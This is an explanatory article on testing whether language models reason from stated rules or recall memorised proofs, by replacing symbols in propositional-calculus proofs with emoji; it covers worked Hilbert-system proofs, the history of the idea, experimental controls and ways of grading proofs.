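# Testing whether language models reason about mathematics by replacing the symbols in standard proofs with emoji

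## What does it mean to change a proof's symbols and keep its logic?

Symbol substitution means consistently replacing the symbols in a mathematical text with others, so that its logical structure stays the same. For example, a proof written with P, Q and an arrow remains valid if every P becomes a frog emoji, every Q a cactus and every arrow a bicycle. Researchers use such substitutions to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that works from the stated rules of a proof system should do about as well with emoji as with the usual symbols, while a model that depends on having seen the usual notation many times may do worse.

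Nobody seems to have published a test that replaces every variable and operator in a proof with pictorial emoji. In the closest published experiment, *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities* (Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo, 2025) replaced a single operator, the implication arrow, with a spade (♠). The original version of a proof or problem uses standard notation, and the substituted version uses the new symbols.

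### Proofs as strings of symbols

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas that ends with the theorem. Each line is a hypothesis, which the proof assumes at the outset, or an axiom, which a proof may use without proving it, or it follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Proofs in ordinary mathematics are looser, with prose and skipped steps, but formal proofs show most clearly why the choice of symbols makes no difference.

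The examples here come from propositional calculus, the branch of logic that deals with true or false statements and ways of combining them. Its variables, such as P and Q, stand for any statement. Its operators, called connectives, are → ("implies"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not"). Dias-Alexiou and colleagues use a Hilbert system with 14 axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which allows one to conclude Q from "P implies Q" and P.

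Two of the 14 axioms are enough for a short proof:

- Axiom 7: (φ → (ψ → φ))
- Axiom 8: ((φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ)))

Each Greek letter can be replaced by any formula, provided the same formula replaces every occurrence of that letter in the axiom. With these axioms and modus ponens, we can prove that implications chain together, so (P → R) follows from (P → Q) and (Q → R). The left-hand proof below is the model answer used by Dias-Alexiou and colleagues. The emoji beside it are an arbitrary choice for illustration.

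| Line | Original version | Substituted version | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (P → Q) | (🐸 🚲 🌵) | hypothesis |
| 2 | (Q → R) | (🌵 🚲 🎈) | hypothesis |
| 3 | ((Q → R) → (P → (Q → R))) | ((🌵 🚲 🎈) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 🎈))) | Axiom 7 |
| 4 | (P → (Q → R)) | (🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 🎈)) | modus ponens, lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ((P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))) | ((🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 🎈)) 🚲 ((🐸 🚲 🌵) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🎈))) | Axiom 8 |
| 6 | ((P → Q) → (P → R)) | ((🐸 🚲 🌵) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🎈)) | modus ponens, lines 4 and 5 |
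| 7 | (P → R) | (🐸 🚲 🎈) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 6 |

To check line 3, a person confirms that it is axiom 7 with (Q → R) in place of φ and P in place of ψ. To check line 4, she confirms that line 3 consists of line 2, then an arrow, then line 4. She doesn't need to know what P is about, or even what the arrow means, because she only compares strings to see whether the same ones appear in the right places. A one-to-one change of symbols preserves which strings match and which differ, so every check that succeeded before still succeeds.

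The general argument goes line by line. Here s(X) is the formula X after the substitution. If a line was an axiom with X in the φ slot, the new line is the rewritten axiom with s(X) in that slot. If Y came by modus ponens from X and (X → Y), then s(X) and (s(X) 🚲 s(Y)) are both in the new list, and s(Y) follows from them by the rewritten rule. So every line in the new list, including the last, is a rewritten axiom or follows by the rewritten rule.

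"Consistent" and "one-to-one" are both doing work in this argument. Consistency means that the axioms, the rule, the hypotheses and the goal all change along with the lines of the proof. With bicycles in the hypotheses and arrows left in the axioms, lines 1 and 6 would no longer fit together. One-to-one means that different operators get different symbols. Suppose ∧ and ∨ both became 🌀. The 14 axioms include (φ → (φ ∨ ψ)) and ((φ ∧ ψ) → ψ). After the merger P would yield (P 🌀 Q), and (P 🌀 Q) would yield Q, so any statement would prove any other and the system would be worthless. (Merging two variables does less harm. If Q and R both became a cactus, the table would still hold a correct proof, just of something less general.)

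### Variables and operators

Renaming a variable such as P is the milder change. P has no fixed meaning, and the axioms contain placeholders that P can fill, so renaming it leaves the axioms unchanged. Mathematicians often rename variables without explanation. For example, f(x) = x² and f(t) = t² define the same function. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues observe that earlier work on mathematical reasoning in language models generally assumed that only the variables differ from problem to problem.

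An operator such as → has a fixed role and appears in both the axioms and the inference rule. Replacing → with ♠ makes the axioms themselves look unfamiliar. A reader without a translation can learn what ♠ means only from the axioms and the rule that contain it.

A reader can work out that ♠ stands for the implication arrow if they know what ¬ means, take the axioms as true and trust modus ponens never to lead from truths to a falsehood. Modus ponens derives B from A and (A ♠ B), so (A ♠ B) must be false when A is true and B is false. Axiom 7, now (φ ♠ (ψ ♠ φ)), makes (A ♠ B) true whenever B is true. Axiom 10, now (¬φ ♠ (φ ♠ ψ)), makes (A ♠ B) true whenever A is false. These cases cover every combination of true and false for A and B, and together they are the definition of implication in propositional calculus.

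If ¬ were replaced as well, the reader would lose that clue and have to work out several meanings together. But the reader doesn't need to work out any of them to write the proof. Someone who never realizes that ♠ means "implies" can still fill the slots of axiom 7 correctly.

### Tables, chairs and beer mugs

The idea that a proof should survive such changes is well over a century old. In lectures of 1882, the geometer Moritz Pasch required that inference in geometry not depend on figures or on the meanings of geometrical terms. He allowed that thinking of the meanings was useful, but not that it was necessary. *Abstraction, Axiomatization and Rigor*, a study of Pasch and David Hilbert, finds fundamental differences between this standard and the one Hilbert proposed not long after. Under both, however, a proof must not depend on what its words denote.

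In September 1891, Hilbert heard Hermann Wiener lecture on the foundations of geometry at a meeting in Halle. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's former student, wrote in 1935 that Hilbert left the lecture very excited and declared that the theorems of geometry would have to stay valid even if one spoke of tables, chairs and beer mugs instead of points, lines and planes. Corry (2006), in *The Origin of Hilbert's Axiomatic Method*, traces the story to this account, written 44 years after the event. Tait (2007), in *Hilbert and Beer Bottles*, cites a slightly different version from Constance Reid's biography, where Hilbert makes the remark in a Berlin railway station on the way home to Königsberg. The exact words are therefore uncertain. Corry also points out that Hilbert had already met the idea of renaming the central concepts while keeping the deductions in Richard Dedekind's book on the nature of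 numbers.

Hilbert's remark about beer mugs concerns only what follows from the axioms of geometry and leaves open where the axioms come from. In a lecture that same year, he said that geometry, unlike number theory, rests on the senses and on experiment.

Hilbert's 1899 book on the foundations of geometry applied this idea. According to *Dedekind's Abstract Concepts* (Sieg and Schlimm, 2014), the book starts from three systems of "things" called points, lines and planes, and leaves the axioms to describe their relations. One group of axioms defines "between". The logician Gottlob Frege objected to this use of axioms and questioned how they could be definitions. Hilbert answered that "between" is a relation for the points of a line that satisfies the five axioms in question. Likewise, when ♠ appears in a list of axioms with no gloss, a reader has only the axioms to define it. The Stanford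 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* gives another example from the same correspondence, in which the theorems would hold of love, law and chimney-sweep if the axioms did.

Mathematicians already encounter milder changes of notation. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues collect several examples. Some logic texts write ⊃ where others write →. The derivative can be written as Leibniz's df/dx, Lagrange's f′ or Newton's ḟ. Physicists write the inner product of two vectors as ⟨·|·⟩, while mathematicians write ⟨·,·⟩. Some authors put a function after its argument, (x)f, instead of before it. A mathematician who changes fields may need time to get used to the new signs, but she does not have to relearn the mathematics she already knows.

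### Recall and derivation in a language model

It is less obvious whether the same is true of a language model, because of how it learns. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are units such as words, parts of words or single symbols. One emoji may be one token or several. During training on an enormous amount of text, the model assigns a probability at each position to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), where each term is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on problems whose answers a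 program can check, but it still writes its proofs token by token.

Suppose many lecture notes contain the seven-line proof above, with the same letters and the same arrow. A model can lower its training error by giving line 6 a high probability after lines 1 to 5 because that string usually follows them. This is recall, which means reproducing a proof or a step seen in training. The model can also lower its error by acquiring something that amounts to applying modus ponens, which would let it derive the step from the given rules and would help with all proofs of this kind, including new ones. Next-token training rewards both, and a model may well end up with some of each.

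Recall is most plausible for standard proofs. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues chose propositional calculus partly because it is a common undergraduate subject and people widely discuss its proofs on sites such as Math Stack Exchange. They infer that the models have probably seen similar proofs, mostly in standard notation. This assumption is reasonable, but they could not check it because they had no access to the training data.

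On the original version, a model can write the same seven lines whether it recalls the proof or derives it, so a grader who reads a perfect proof learns very little about how the model produced it. Teachers have the same trouble with students who memorize the textbook, and they also respond by changing the question. The substituted version helps because the frog-and-bicycle proof is very unlikely to have been in the training text, while the prompt contains everything needed to derive it.

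If a model uses the stated rules, it should write correct proofs about as often in the new symbols as in the old. It should substitute correctly into the axioms, and the conclusions it draws by modus ponens should follow from the lines it cites. Its mistakes should be similar in both versions. If the model instead depends on familiar strings, it should write fewer correct proofs in the new symbols, even though the logic is no harder. It should also make particular mistakes, such as writing the old arrow instead of a spade, or including a line from the textbook proof with a justification that does not support it.

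A grader can check the predictions of both hypotheses without defining "understanding". But the two hypotheses don't cover everything a real model might do. For example, a model could translate ♠ back into →, recall the original proof, and rewrite it in the new symbols. Its output would then look as if the model had derived it.

### The spade as an emoji

The symbol ♠, which Dias-Alexiou and colleagues used, is an emoji character under Unicode, the standard that gives every character of digital text its own number. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026) defines an emoji as a colourful pictograph for use inline in text. An emoji may be represented by an image, one encoded character or a sequence of several, such as the astronaut emoji, which joins a person to a rocket with an invisible character between them. An emoji character is any character with the property "Emoji" in Unicode's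 data files. The Unicode Consortium's *Emoji Data for UTS #51* (2025) lists ♠ as one, with the number U+2660 and the name "spade suit".

An experimenter who wants symbols with no prior mathematical use cannot just draw them at random from the emoji list. The list includes the digits 0 to 9, because they are building blocks for the keycap emoji, as well as heavy signs for plus, minus, times, divide and equals. It also includes the heavy arrow ➡ (U+27A1), though not the plain arrow → (U+2192).

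The spade is also a borderline emoji. Many characters on the list can appear either in a plain form that takes the colour of the surrounding text or as a coloured picture. ♠ is plain by default, unlike the frog, which is a coloured picture by default. A writer who wants the coloured spade adds an invisible character, U+FE0F, after ♠.

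## How is an emoji version of a proof made?

To make an emoji version, an experimenter takes a proof in standard notation, decides which symbols to replace, and makes the same replacements in everything the model will read, including the axioms and the goal. The proof of (P → P), "P implies P", is short enough to show in full. It needs modus ponens and the same two axioms as the seven-line proof above:

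- Axiom 7: (φ → (ψ → φ))
- Axiom 8: ((φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ)))

### A five-line proof

(P → P) is easy to prove in natural deduction, a style of proof that allows temporary assumptions. Milne Publishing's *Part III*, from an open logic textbook, explains that one assumes P, repeats it and concludes (P → P). A Hilbert system has no rule for this, so one has to find instances of the axioms that lead to (P → P) by modus ponens.

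The proof is easier to find by working backwards from the goal, (P → P). Axiom 8 ends in (φ → χ), which becomes the goal when φ and χ are both P. To reach the goal from this instance of axiom 8, we need to prove (P → (ψ → P)) and (P → ψ). The first is an instance of axiom 7 for any ψ, and the second is one if ψ is (P → P). This gives the proof on the left below, which also appears line for line in *Examples of Proofs I*, a page of logic notes on Kent State University's website.

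For the substituted version, let P become 🐸 and → become 🚲. The axioms, the rule and the goal change first:

- Axiom 7: (φ 🚲 (ψ 🚲 φ))
- Axiom 8: ((φ 🚲 (ψ 🚲 χ)) 🚲 ((φ 🚲 ψ) 🚲 (φ 🚲 χ)))
- Modus ponens: from (φ 🚲 ψ) and φ, conclude ψ
- Goal: (🐸 🚲 🐸)

| Line | Original version | Substituted version | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((P → ((P → P) → P)) → ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P))) | ((🐸 🚲 ((🐸 🚲 🐸) 🚲 🐸)) 🚲 ((🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸))) | Axiom 8 |
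| 2 | (P → ((P → P) → P)) | (🐸 🚲 ((🐸 🚲 🐸) 🚲 🐸)) | Axiom 7 |
| 3 | ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)) | ((🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (P → (P → P)) | (🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) | Axiom 7 |
| 5 | (P → P) | (🐸 🚲 🐸) | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |

The Greek letters stay because they only mark slots. An experimenter could turn them into emoji too, but would then have to tell the model which emoji mark slots. The brackets stay because they show how the formulas are grouped.

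The proof also works for longer formulas. *Axiomatic system*, a page of notes on the same kind of proof, points out that a derivation written once with α standing for any formula proves every formula of the form α → α.

Replacing every P in the raw text with 🐸 would also change letters that aren't mathematical symbols. "Prove" would become "🐸rove", and MP, the usual abbreviation for modus ponens, would become "M🐸". Real articles are harder to convert, because "a" can be an English word or a variable. In *BERT is not The Count*, Li, Ziser and colleagues (2023) labelled every symbol as text or mathematics before replacing any. They also treated the same letter in two fonts as two symbols, because x and a bold **x** in one article usually stand for different objects.

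### How a replacement can break the proof

Suppose one frog in line 4 becomes a cactus by mistake, so the line reads (🐸 🚲 (🌵 🚲 🐸)). This is still an instance of axiom 7, with a frog for φ and a cactus for ψ. But line 3 starts with (🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)), which no longer matches line 4, so modus ponens does not give line 5. If the cactus also went into the matching places in lines 1, 2 and 3, the proof would be correct again, because ψ could have been (Q → P) from the start.

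A leftover arrow causes an error sooner. If line 4 reads (🐸 🚲 (🐸 → 🐸)), it is not an instance of axiom 7.

Using one emoji for two operators, as with 🌀 for ∧ and ∨, can make the whole system worthless, and it is easier to miss than either slip. Suppose 🚲 stands for both → and ∧. The five lines do not change, since they contain no ∧. But the 14 axioms used by Dias-Alexiou and colleagues include ((φ ∧ ψ) → ψ), which becomes ((φ 🚲 ψ) 🚲 ψ). With 🐸 in both slots, this is ((🐸 🚲 🐸) 🚲 🐸), and modus ponens with line 5 then gives 🐸. Two more lines therefore turn the proof that P implies P into a proof of P, whatever P is, and a model that wrote them would be following the stated rules.

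The experimenter can find a stray cactus or a leftover arrow by putting a known correct proof through the replacement and checking every line again. This check misses an emoji that stands for two different symbols, because every line of a correct proof stays correct even when symbols share an emoji. The experimenter can catch this error by reversing the replacement in the whole prompt, including the axioms, and seeing whether the original text comes back.

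Some symbols should not change, because the problem depends on what they mean outside it. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning problems, remaps every token in its purely symbolic tasks, but not in tasks about subjects such as chemical elements or alphabetical order. Propositional calculus mostly avoids this trouble, since the axioms and the rule contain everything a proof may use.

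### Variables, operators or both

The goal of the example can be rewritten in three ways. Replacing only the variable gives (🐸 → 🐸), which tests whether a model relies on the usual letters. Replacing only the operator, as Dias-Alexiou and colleagues did, gives (P 🚲 P), which tests whether it relies on the arrow. Replacing both gives the full emoji version, (🐸 🚲 🐸), but if accuracy falls there, nobody can tell which change was responsible, so all three versions are worth running on the same problems.

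*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the symbols in calculations, though not in proofs. One of its problems asks for the bitwise "and" of two strings of zeros and ones, which has a 1 only where both strings have a 1. In the original version, the model is given several solved examples, such as 01000110 binary_and 00011111 = 00000110, and then an unsolved one. When everything is replaced, the solved example above becomes JQJJJQQJ q5nbmvYbnD JJJQQQQQ z, with the answer JJJJJQQJ. Other versions change only the operands (the values the operation acts on) or only the operator's name.

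Changing the operands lowered accuracy more than renaming the operator did. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, accuracy fell by 42 percentage points with new operands and by 11 with a new operator name. Proofs may not show the same pattern. In these problems, the solved examples show what the operation does, so its name is nearly redundant, and a model still given zeros and ones can probably guess that the operation is "and". In the Hilbert system used here, by contrast, the arrow appears in the rule and in 13 of the 14 axioms.

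### What else is in the prompt

The words in a proof can reveal what its symbols mean. If the rule is still called "modus ponens", a model that knows any logic can tell that 🚲 means "implies" without studying the axioms. The prompt used by Dias-Alexiou and colleagues labels the rule MP. A stricter version would call it "Rule 1" and omit phrases such as "propositional calculus" and "prove the implication". Comparing the two versions shows how much the wording helps.

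In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026, not the Li of the 2023 study) scrambled the names of all the definitions, operators, axioms and theorems in the Natural Number Game. The game has 68 exercises that build up arithmetic from axioms in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Li gave the models the scrambled definitions and earlier theorems to work from. Each character in a name changes with probability λ^2.5, where λ is a noise level between 0 and 1. About 2% of characters change at λ = 0.2, about 28% at 0.6, and all of them at 1.

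Li reports that partially scrambling the names occasionally lowered accuracy more than scrambling them completely, and suggests that half-readable names distract a model from the logic. That is possible, but with 68 exercises and five attempts at each, the occasional dips could also be due to chance. The result is still a reason to include versions in an emoji test that keep some of the original wording.

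The symbol key is a list in the prompt that matches each new symbol to the old one it stands for. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses one for additions of three- to five-digit numbers. For example, the prompt defines "capital" as 2 and "France" as the plus sign, then gives a sum in these words. The model has to translate the sum and work it out, and the experimenters accept an answer in digits or in the new symbols.

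If the model is given a key showing which symbol each emoji replaces, it can easily translate the problem back and recall the textbook proof, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it could derive a proof itself. If it fails but can prove the original version, it probably has trouble keeping track of the symbols.

Ma and colleagues gave no key, so their models had to infer the rule from the solved examples. This can sometimes be done without recovering the original meaning. In the example above, J stands for 0 and Q for 1, but someone who reads J as 1 and Q as 0 will find that "or" fits all the examples and will write the same answers.

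But people also find it harder to infer a rule than to apply one. Ma and colleagues gave some of the fully replaced problems to computer science undergraduates, who got 97% right on bitwise operations but only 47% on operations with strings of letters. So a model's failure on the string problems doesn't necessarily mean that it depends on familiar symbols.

An experimenter can withhold the key to an emoji proof and supply the axioms instead, so that the prompt still contains everything the model needs. If emoji replace only the variables, the experimenter can also leave out the axioms and assume that the model knows them. If an emoji replaces the operator, leaving out both the key and the axioms makes the problem meaningless, since (🐸 🚲 🐸) could stand for (P ∧ P), which has no proof.

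The number of axioms in the prompt also matters. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues gave either all 14 or only those used in the reference proof. The proof of (P → P) needs two. Given just those two, the model only has to fill their slots correctly, while given all 14, it also has to choose which two to use.

### New symbols or old ones in new roles

Instead of bringing in emoji, an experimenter can exchange familiar symbols among themselves. Swap → and ∧ throughout, and axiom 7 becomes (φ ∧ (ψ ∧ φ)) while the goal becomes (P ∧ P). The five-line proof still works, because the rules have changed in the same way. But a model that reads ∧ as "and" will see an axiom that is plainly false and a goal that nobody could prove. So a swap tests whether the model can set aside a meaning it already knows, and a new symbol tests whether it can manage without one. Emoji with distracting meanings of their own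 fall somewhere in between. (When swapping, the program must make both replacements at once. If it changes every → to ∧ and then every ∧ to →, only arrows are left.)

Results from a single set of replacement symbols are weak evidence. If a model does badly when ♠ replaces the arrow, the cause could be the loss of the arrow or something about ♠ itself. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues used only ♠ and left other replacements for future work. De Leeuw and colleagues used a different key for each prompt, and Ma and colleagues drew a new random one-to-one replacement for each problem.

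With 100 candidate emoji, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible draws for P and →. Every model should get the same draws, or one may do better because it had easier symbols. The program must also make sure that every symbol changes. In the bitwise example, "binary_and" became "q5nbmvYbnD", and both n's happened to stay the same.

A model also cannot have practised on a fresh draw of emoji. Practice with replaced symbols does help, though perhaps only on some types of problem. When Ma and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems with replaced symbols, its accuracy on such problems rose from 13% to 60% for bitwise operations but fell from 27% to 25% for strings.

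### Write, complete, check or translate

Writing the whole proof is the hardest task, since the model has to choose the axioms, fill their slots and put the lines in order. It also takes the most work to grade, because a theorem has many correct proofs. For example, the version with a cactus in lines 1 to 4 is as correct as the one in the table.

Completing a proof is easier to mark. *ProofGap* (2026) does this on a large scale with standard notation. It turns the steps of textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 gaps for models to prove, and a program checks the answers. In a short emoji proof, however, a model may be able to fill a gap by copying. Line 1 of the example consists of line 2, a bicycle and line 3, and line 3 consists of line 4, a bicycle and line 5. Line 1 therefore contains every later line in full. Line 1 is a little harder to fill in, but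 a model could still get it by joining lines 2 and 3 with a bicycle.

An experimenter can also plant an error and ask the model to find it. The stray cactus in line 4 would be a good one, as long as the experimenter marks line 5 as the correct answer. Line 4 contains the change but is still a valid instance of axiom 7, and line 5 is the first line that doesn't follow.

Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write proofs, check them and fill gaps in them, all in a small formal language that a program can verify. Models often wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they correctly rejected when shown those steps in isolation. The study didn't test new symbols, but its result suggests that an emoji experiment with only one kind of task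 could give a skewed view of a model's abilities.

The last option is to have the model translate the emoji proof back into standard notation. This requires no proving, and with a key it is close to copying. Without a key, it shows whether the model has recognized the logic behind the symbols, and so whether it could have worked from the original proof instead. Models do sometimes translate a problem into standard symbols to solve it. In one of the bitwise problems, where Z stood for 0 and 3 for 1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote out the strings as zeros and ones, computed the "and", and converted the result back. In Li's test with Lean, by contrast, no model tried to map the scrambled names back to the originals or mentioned the standard axioms of arithmetic, though this covers only what the models wrote down.

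### Control versions

An emoji version differs from the original in several ways at once. Its symbols are rare in mathematical text, they are pictures of something, and they may take up more tokens. Control versions change fewer of these things at a time. Here is line 4 in four notations:

| Version | Line 4 |
|---|---|
| Original | (P → (P → P)) |
| Rare but real notation | (P ⊃ (P ⊃ P)) |
| Random letters | (wq zk (wq zk wq)) |
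| Emoji | (🐸 🚲 (🐸 🚲 🐸)) |

A model has probably seen ⊃ used for "implies", only less often than →. If accuracy falls with ⊃ as well, rarity alone is enough to lower it. If accuracy falls with 🚲 but not with ⊃, the drop seems to depend on whether the model has seen the symbol in this role before. The ⊃ version changes only the operator, so for a fair comparison the emoji version should too. Some historical notations are unsuitable because they change the order of the symbols as well as their shapes. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, for example, put the operator first and used no brackets, so line 4 would be CpCpp.

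Random letters have no mathematical use and depict nothing, so they help separate the effect of novelty from the effect of the pictures. De Leeuw and colleagues used meaningless letter strings, such as "ahxa" and "rcxxy", this way in the mildest of their four conditions. The next condition has unrelated words, and the other two have words that form whole sentences or requests. They kept the strings and unrelated words roughly as long as the words in the sentences. Li likewise set the rates at which characters were added and removed so that the scrambled names stayed about as long as the real ones.

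The length of an emoji proof should be measured in tokens. The five lines of the original proof contain P 23 times and → 18 times. If each of these symbols takes one token and each emoji takes three, the emoji version is 82 tokens longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake even if it interprets every symbol correctly. Researchers can avoid this by running candidate emoji through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and keeping those that take as many tokens as the symbols they replace. If too few emoji qualify, researchers can instead compare the emoji proof with a version that uses random letter strings with the same number of tokens as the emoji.

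Ma and colleagues drew their symbols from letters and digits that are single tokens for Llama-2 7B. They used the same pool for models from several other companies, whose tokenizers may split the text differently. This probably matters little for letters and digits but could matter a lot for emoji.

### An early test with graded replacements

Li, Ziser and colleagues had already compared several degrees of symbol replacement in 2023, on a different task and with much weaker models than today's. They collected about 184,000 pairs of statements and proofs from research articles and trained models to find the proof that belongs to each statement, rather than to write proofs. The models turned a statement and a proof into two lists of numbers, **s** and **p**, and computed a score **s**ᵀ**Wp** + b, where training adjusts **W** and b so that true pairs score high.

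The authors changed letters only in the proof, not in the statement, so this was also not symbol substitution in the strict sense. They wanted to imitate searching for a proof written by someone else, who would probably use other letters. They replaced only symbols that occur in both the statement and the proof, and left alone π and letters such as ℝ, which usually have a fixed meaning.

The table gives the share of statements for which the best type of model, a version of Google's BERT trained from scratch on mathematical articles, ranked the right proof first. In the last column, no article had pairs in both the training data and the test data.

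| Symbols in the proof | Example | Trained on the same kind of replacement | Trained on unchanged proofs | Trained on unchanged proofs, articles kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kept | aₙ = aₙ₋₁ + aₙ₋₂ | 67.1% | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| Half replaced | xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₂ | 57.2% | 36.4% | 13.8% |
| All replaced | xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₋₂ | 52.5% | 25.4% | 3.7% |
| Permuted | nₐ = nₐ₋₁ + nₐ₋₂ | 66.5% | 62.2% | 48.6% |

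A model trained on unchanged proofs relied heavily on the statement and the proof sharing the same letters. With the articles kept apart, replacing the shared letters lowered its score from 57.5% to 3.7%. Permuting them lowered the score by only 9 points, although a person who had just read a statement about aₙ would be confused by a proof about nₐ. The model seems to have relied on which letters occurred and made little use of their roles. The small drop is a bad sign here because the statement kept its old letters, so the permuted proof no longer fitted it. If the statement's letters had been permuted in the same way, a small drop would have been a good sign.

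Replacing symbols in the training proofs changed which tokens the models were estimated to rely on most. The model trained on unchanged proofs relied on the formulas, while the one trained on fully replaced proofs relied on words such as "module" and "semistable". Training on half-replaced proofs gave the best compromise. With articles kept separate, a model trained on half-replaced proofs found the right proof 39.9% of the time when all the shared letters were new, and 50.7% when none were.

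The authors also tried protecting letters that have a customary meaning in a field, such as P for probability and E for expected value. They trained a model on proofs that were fully replaced except for these letters, then tested it on probability articles where the protected letters stayed and half the other shared letters were new. Protecting the letters raised accuracy from 41.4% to 44.8%.

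## How is the effect of the new symbols measured?

An experimenter has to grade every proof and then compare the grades on the original and substituted versions. A grader who marks down unusual but valid proofs can produce a false drop in the grades. Comparing two percentages can also miss a real drop.

### Grading by people, by reference proof or by another model

An expert can grade a proof by checking it line by line. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues used human graders in their spade experiment. People can tell a copying error from a misunderstanding, which is useful for learning how a model fails. But they are slow, and long proofs in emoji are tiring to check. Translating these proofs back into standard notation first makes grading easier, and graders then usually can't tell which version a proof came from.

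Comparing the model's proof with a reference proof is easier, but it penalizes other valid proofs. In the five-line proof of (🐸 🚲 🐸), ψ was (🐸 🚲 🐸). If a model uses (🌵 🚲 🐸) for ψ throughout, its proof is correct, but only the last of its five lines matches the reference, so scoring by matching lines would give it 20%. If the model instead copies the reference but puts a 🌵 in line 4 by mistake, the proof is invalid but would score 80%.

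Arkoudas and Batzoglou make this objection to earlier work on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that scored proofs by how many words, definitions and cited results they shared with a reference proof. They grant that these scores correlated strongly with human judgments. That may be enough to rank models, but a substitution test has to detect a change of perhaps a few percentage points in one model. If the new symbols merely led a model to choose different proofs, its similarity score would fall as if the model had become worse at proving theorems.

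Researchers also use language models as graders and warn them about this problem. A grading prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) includes a reference solution and a marking scheme from 0 to 7, but states that other solutions may be valid and that the scheme is only advisory. The stricter rules in *RefGrader* (2025) allow a different main step but give it no credit if its justification is incomplete.

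How well this measurement works depends on the grader. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) had models from three companies grade the same 50 solutions to competition problems, and each pair of graders agreed on at least 49. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models 300 formal proofs to check, of which 247 were correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 96% of the proofs correctly, while DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct ones. An experimenter should therefore first test a grader on proofs of known quality, including some in the new symbols if it will grade such proofs.

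### Letting a program check the proof

A program can grade formal proofs, since every check is a comparison of strings. It needs no reference proof and accepts every valid proof.

If the program was written for standard notation, the experimenter can reverse the substitution before running it, but this can hide a mistake. Suppose the model falls back on the old arrow and writes line 4 of the five-line proof as (🐸 🚲 (🐸 → 🐸)). Reversing the substitution turns the bicycle into an arrow too, so the line looks correct. The test is meant to catch this kind of mistake, so the experimenter should check for old symbols before reversing the substitution, or have the program check the proof directly against the rewritten axioms.

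A program that only tests whether formulas are logically equivalent can check translations but not proofs. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), one model described a logical formula as an everyday scenario without using logical words, and another tried to recover the formula. The experimenters accepted any equivalent formula, so writing "Q and P" for "P and Q" would not count as an error. The same check would work when a model translates an emoji formula back into standard notation. In a proof, however, a model could "prove" (P → P) by writing down any axiom, because all theorems of propositional calculus are true in every case and therefore equivalent to one another.

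The program also needs a rule for handling small errors, and that choice can matter more than the symbols do. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, most of them in NDL, a small natural deduction language whose full description fits in a short prompt. In NDL, "implies" is written as ==> and "and" as &. In one task, 24 models wrote proofs for 400 problems in propositional logic, and two versions of the checker graded the proofs.

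The strict version rejected any departure from the rules of NDL. The lenient version repaired missing brackets and semicolons, ignored double negations, and accepted (B & A) where (A & B) was due. It still rejected conclusions that didn't follow. These are some of the results:

| Model | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
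| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

On average, the lenient checker raised a model's score by 19 percentage points. Models with mid-range scores gained most, because they often produced the right plan but wrote it down badly. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English and then failed because it grouped p₁ & p₂ & p₃ as ((p₁ & p₂) & p₃), although the prompt included the rule that NDL groups it as (p₁ & (p₂ & p₃)).

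ProofGrid did not change any symbols, but a substitution test would face the same choice between a strict and a lenient checker. If emoji made a model lose track of brackets, a strict checker would show a large drop in score and a lenient one might show none. Together, those results would indicate that the model had trouble writing the proof rather than planning it. The experimenter should therefore report both scores and grade both versions of each problem by the same rules.

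### The accuracy drop

The simplest measure of the effect is the accuracy drop. Ma and colleagues call it the memory-dependence score, Δ. If Γ (gamma) is the share of problems that a model solves in the original version, and Γ_M is the share it solves after a replacement of symbols M, then

Δ = Γ − Γ_M.

A model that solves 80% of the originals and 65% of the substituted versions has a Δ of 0.15. Ma and colleagues argue that a model that reasons abstractly should have a Δ close to zero.

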